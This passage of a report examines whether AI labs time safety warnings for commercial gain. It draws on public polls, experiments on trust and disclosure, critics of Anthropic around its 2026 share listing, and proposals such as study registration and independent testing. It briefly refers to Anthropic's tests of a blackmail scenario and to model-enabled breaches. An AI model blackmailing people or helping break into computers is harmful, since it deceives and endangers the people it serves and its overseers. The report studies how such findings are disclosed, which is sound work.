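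| Survey of US adults in 2026 | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 18–19 June, 1,690 people | Whom the companies' proposed rules are designed to benefit | Companies 43%, public 9%, both equally 15%, not sure 33% |
| Verasight, same survey | Who should have the final say when government and companies disagree about safety | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September, 1,277 people | Whether AI companies have done too little to prevent serious harm | Worried that they have: 73% |
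| Quinnipiac University Poll, 24–27 September, 1,202 people | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | Do not trust them: 74% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, same survey | Whether future AI could threaten human survival | Concerned: 73% |

What people say about AI oversight depends on the options a survey offers. In 2025 Gallup found that 54% of respondents wanted the government to make the rules and 53% wanted companies to write them together, but only 16% would let each company make its own. Seventy-two percent wanted independent experts to run safety tests. In a 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, companies came fourth among the bodies that respondents thought should decide how advanced AI develops, behind two kinds of scientific organization and national regulators.

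None of these pollsters seems to have asked whether labs time their warnings for commercial advantage, or measured trust in a lab before and after a suspiciously timed publication. The surveys show widespread distrust, but they can't establish that timing caused any of it.

### Experiments on warnings and motives

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people believe an AI lab's warning less when it is released alongside a product, so experiments in medicine, law and marketing are the best available guide to how the timing might affect trust. Researchers could easily test this by giving all participants the same warning from Anthropic and telling a random half that the company launched a model the same day.

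People discount a message when they see a motive behind it. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published an experiment in which 269 American doctors read summaries of invented drug trials. The researchers randomly varied the stated funder of each trial. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when the funder was a drug company as when it was the government's National Institutes of Health. The doctors discounted rigorous trials as much as weak ones. This probably carries over well to readers of system cards, because they are also judging technical work by an interested party. But the doctors were reacting to who paid for the trial, and a lab pays for its research whenever it publishes, so the experiment doesn't show whether timing affects trust.

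Publishing safety research after a launch might not help public trust much either. Kelley Main and colleagues found in 2007 that shoppers trusted a clerk less if the clerk flattered them, even when the compliment came after they had paid and the clerk had nothing left to gain. People who have learned to expect a sales pitch may see one in a safety paper whenever it is published.

A company can gain credibility by revealing its own bad news first, which psychologists call "stealing thunder". Kipling Williams and colleagues tested this in 1993 with mock trials, using about 250 students in a criminal case and 150 in a civil one. Damaging evidence did less harm when the side it hurt brought it up first. By this logic, Anthropic should have lost less trust by promptly disclosing its three breaches than Google did by waiting for a newspaper to ask. But the jurors heard the evidence whichever side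 raised it. A lab that keeps quiet may never be found out, so it can still expect to do better by saying nothing.

In a 2003 study of mock trials, Lara Dolnik and colleagues found that "stealing thunder", or disclosing damaging information before the other side does, stopped working once the opposing lawyer told jurors it was a tactic. Sacks and Marcus do much the same when they call a lab's disclosures marketing. If readers respond as those jurors did, a lab's executives will notice that the accusation removes the reward for candour, whether or not it is true.

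Repeated alarms can also wear people out. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and estimated that they killed 12% to 29% more people where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher. The study used historical records, so something else about those places may explain part of the difference. People also know within the hour whether a tornado warning was false, but nobody can yet say whether an AI warning about the next decade was. The GPT-2 warning is one of the few that critics can fairly count as a false alarm.

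The public shows little sign of tiring of the warnings so far. Bull (2026) reports in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% held that view in October 2026, seven years after GPT-2. But that summer's break-ins had given people a visible harm to connect with the warnings, and a few quiet years might change their view. Experiments by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn suggest a partial remedy. When people had to decide when to salt icy roads, being told the probability of frost improved their decisions more than a modest cut in false alarms did. A lab could likewise say how likely it thinks a danger is.

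Some warnings make a product more attractive. In a 2009 study, Marije Nije Bijvank and colleagues gave 310 Dutch children and teenagers descriptions of invented video games. Age limits and violence labels made the games more appealing, even to seven-year-olds. Warnings on many other products work as intended. In a 2016 trial with 2,149 American smokers, 40% of those whose packs carried pictures of disease tried to quit within four weeks, compared with 34% of those whose packs carried the usual text. Mythos Preview resembles the video games, because Anthropic described something exciting and told most people they couldn't have it. A business considering whether to give Claude access to its email is closer to the smokers, because it would bear the harm itself.

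Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* argues that warnings have become bad marketing for the whole industry. It cites a March 2026 NBC poll in which 57% said the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. One lab might still win business customers with a warning that turns the general public against AI. Slowing down may also be good for business. According to Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, a large majority of AI users support a slowdown and say it would help build trust in the models.

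### Distrust from opposite sides

A figure such as Quinnipiac's 74% includes people who disagree about almost everything else. Sacks and Yann LeCun, a French AI researcher, think labs exaggerate the danger to win regulation that shuts out competitors. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, expects the leading companies to use safety to justify a "wall" around their business. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* quotes him calling this "genius".

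Many safety advocates think the danger is real and that the labs' warnings are a way of avoiding action. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk serves to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act. Marcus told Daily Sabah that talk of a slowdown sounded to him like "pre-IPO marketing" aimed at the public backlash against AI.

The best-known attack of this kind is the MisAnthropic Statement, which the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published on 18 November 2026. It says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that benefit itself. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 prominent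 signatories, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* later claimed more than 1,000. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the signatories included two Nobel laureates, as well as people who want AI to advance faster and people who want it to advance more slowly.

The change to the scaling policy is documented, and the statement's complaint about the race agrees with thezvi's reading of the S-1. The center's charge that Anthropic lobbied to weaken bills in California and New York is harder to assess, because a company can ask for changes to a bill for good or bad reasons. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the letter is about the company's conduct and isn't a technical test of its models.

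The critics also chose their date, releasing their statement the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. One signatory, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, urged investors to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones". If a lab had picked that day to influence investors, people would call it strategic timing. The date was probably better for publicity than for stopping the sale, since large investors usually place their orders before the last day. Anthropic raised its $81 billion anyway. The timing doesn't make the critics' charges false, and Anthropic is entitled to ask that its own publications not be dismissed because their dates look convenient.

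Sacks has made a similar complaint about Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September. *Follow the Power*, a partisan defence of Sacks by amuseonx, claims that the Wall Street Journal published its exclusive 18 minutes before Coxon posted his resignation. If so, Coxon had briefed the paper in advance, as labs do before a launch. He insisted that his post was not marketing, but Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?* reports that some commentators were unconvinced, even though he had given up his job to make the warning.

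Coxon's resignation also bears on the original charge. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi argues that companies trying to spread fear would encourage frightened employees to speak. Instead, the labs discourage it, and some people feel they have to resign first. That is fair evidence against a general campaign of fear, though a company might want to control which fears reach the public. Some employees also speak without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

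In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), Reed Albergotti, a journalist who describes himself as experienced in judging corporate spin, concluded that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". He also quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agrees that the staff are worried but thinks this makes the company hypocritical. Evidence of sincerity therefore weakens Sacks's criticism but strengthens that of critics like Shapira. More warnings would satisfy some safety advocates but confirm what Sacks already believes.

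A third group objects to the subject of the warnings. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, told Daily Sabah that "the real danger is not in the future" and pointed to job losses and surveillance. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, says talk of extinction draws attention away from risks such as military AI that already helps kill people. In 2023, when the heads of several labs signed a statement on extinction, the linguist Emily Bender called it "a media stunt" that distracted from present harm, according to Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*.

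Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this objection by showing headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some headlines were about catastrophe, and others were about present harm or benefits. Their 2025 paper reports that the catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harm, which remained the greater concern. This is good evidence that distant risks don't crowd out present ones in the minds of ordinary readers. But Shoker's complaint is mainly about what companies and governments work on, and lawmakers' limited time may still force them to choose between the two.

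### The cost of each mistake

Learning that a lab had a commercial motive for issuing a warning should make the warning less informative, but it shouldn't persuade anyone that the danger is absent. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can break into hospital computers. A lab then issues a warning, and the reader believes it would do so 90% of the time if the danger were real and 30% of the time if it weren't. The reader should raise the estimate to 25%. If the reader later learns that the lab would have issued the warning either way, the estimate should return to 10% but go no lower.

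The difference matters mostly for expensive precautions. A precaution that would save the hospital $20 million if the danger is real is worth $5 million at a 25% probability and $2 million at 10%. A $1 million repair is therefore worthwhile even if the hospital distrusts the lab, but a $4 million repair is worthwhile only if it believes the lab. Software makers had good reason to act on the Mythos findings whatever they thought of Anthropic's motives, because they could check the flaws and repair them fairly cheaply. An industry-wide slowdown would cost far more, so the labs' credibility matters much more in deciding whether to slow down.

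Mistaking marketing for a warning also does harm. Customers may overpay for access to a model that sounds dangerous, lawmakers may adopt rules that protect the leading labs, and people may be less attentive to a real danger later. These losses are usually smaller than those from ignoring a true warning of catastrophe, but they are much more likely, and a bad law can last for decades.

Distrust can also stop people from believing good news. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* cites a survey in which about 88% of scientists considered genetically modified food safe, while the share of Americans who agreed fell to 37% in 2014 and 27% in 2020. A lab that people suspect of exaggerating danger will probably also struggle to convince them that a model is safe.

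### Taking the date out of the lab's hands

Promises won't remove the suspicion. On the day of the IPO, Amodei said that Anthropic would "not bend to either business nor political pressure" over safety. A trust with a public mission can appoint four of the company's seven directors, but NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* notes that the founders and voting shareholders can together dissolve it. Even if the trust works perfectly, the company still chooses when to publish.

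A fixed calendar would be the simplest remedy. A lab could release all its alarming research on, say, the first Monday of each quarter, whatever else it was doing. It could still move a launch to coincide with the report, but delaying or rushing a product costs much more than moving a blog post. Findings would wait about six and a half weeks on average, though, and labs would be tempted to stretch any exception made for urgent ones.

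Registration goes further, because it also reveals studies that labs never publish. Before running a major test, a lab would record the scenario, the models, the number of runs, what counts as a bad result and when it will publish. That would have shown how many versions of the blackmail scenario Anthropic tried, and made it harder for DeepMind to shelve an unflattering comparison unnoticed. Registration suits planned studies better than open-ended attempts to break a model, where the testers don't know what they are looking for.

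In 2005 leading medical journals began to refuse to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance, and in 2007 Congress required many trials to post their results, normally within a year of finishing data collection. That deadline doesn't depend on when the company sells the drug, although companies can get a delay for a product that regulators have not yet approved.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large, government-funded trials of treatments for heart disease. Researchers began registering such trials in 2000. Before then, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of 25 afterwards. Other things changed over the same years, but one would expect this fall if researchers had previously chosen which outcome to emphasize after seeing the data.

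Registration worked much less well where nobody enforced it. In 2009, Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues found that the published main outcome differed from the registered one in 31% of properly registered trials. In 2020, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under the American law. Only 41% had results reported by the deadline, and 36% had none reported at all. The government had not yet fined anyone. An AI registry without penalties would probably have similar gaps, but outsiders could still see which results were missing.

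Outside evaluators, such as METR in its review of Anthropic, can decide when their findings are published only if they don't need the lab's permission. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's AI testing centre and now works for an evaluator, doubts whether labs will grant access without undermining evaluators' "independence and credibility". Labs also choose their evaluators and can refuse to invite a critical one back.

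Funding an independent testing body is another difficulty. Demis Hassabis has proposed one that the leading labs would fund, according to Fortune (2026). If the fee were compulsory rather than voluntary, the labs would find it harder to punish the body by withholding money. Requiring it to publish within a set number of days after a test would stop either side from choosing when the results come out. The Center for AI Safety claims that Anthropic's leaders are already "roughly" the only funders of AI safety organizations, which discourages criticism. That looks exaggerated, since a fund associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn also gives these organizations millions of dollars. But Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, so his money isn't entirely separate from the company.

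Companies already face deadlines for reporting incidents, but the reports go to officials. Lawmakers could require the officials to publish each report after 30 days, with a short extension if the victim was still repairing the flaw. Similar rules for stolen personal data seem to have helped modestly. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues estimated in 2011 that laws requiring American companies to tell people about these breaches reduced the resulting identity theft by about 6%. If a 30-day rule had covered Google's three breaches, the public would have learned of them in late August, about three weeks before the Wall Street Journal asked.
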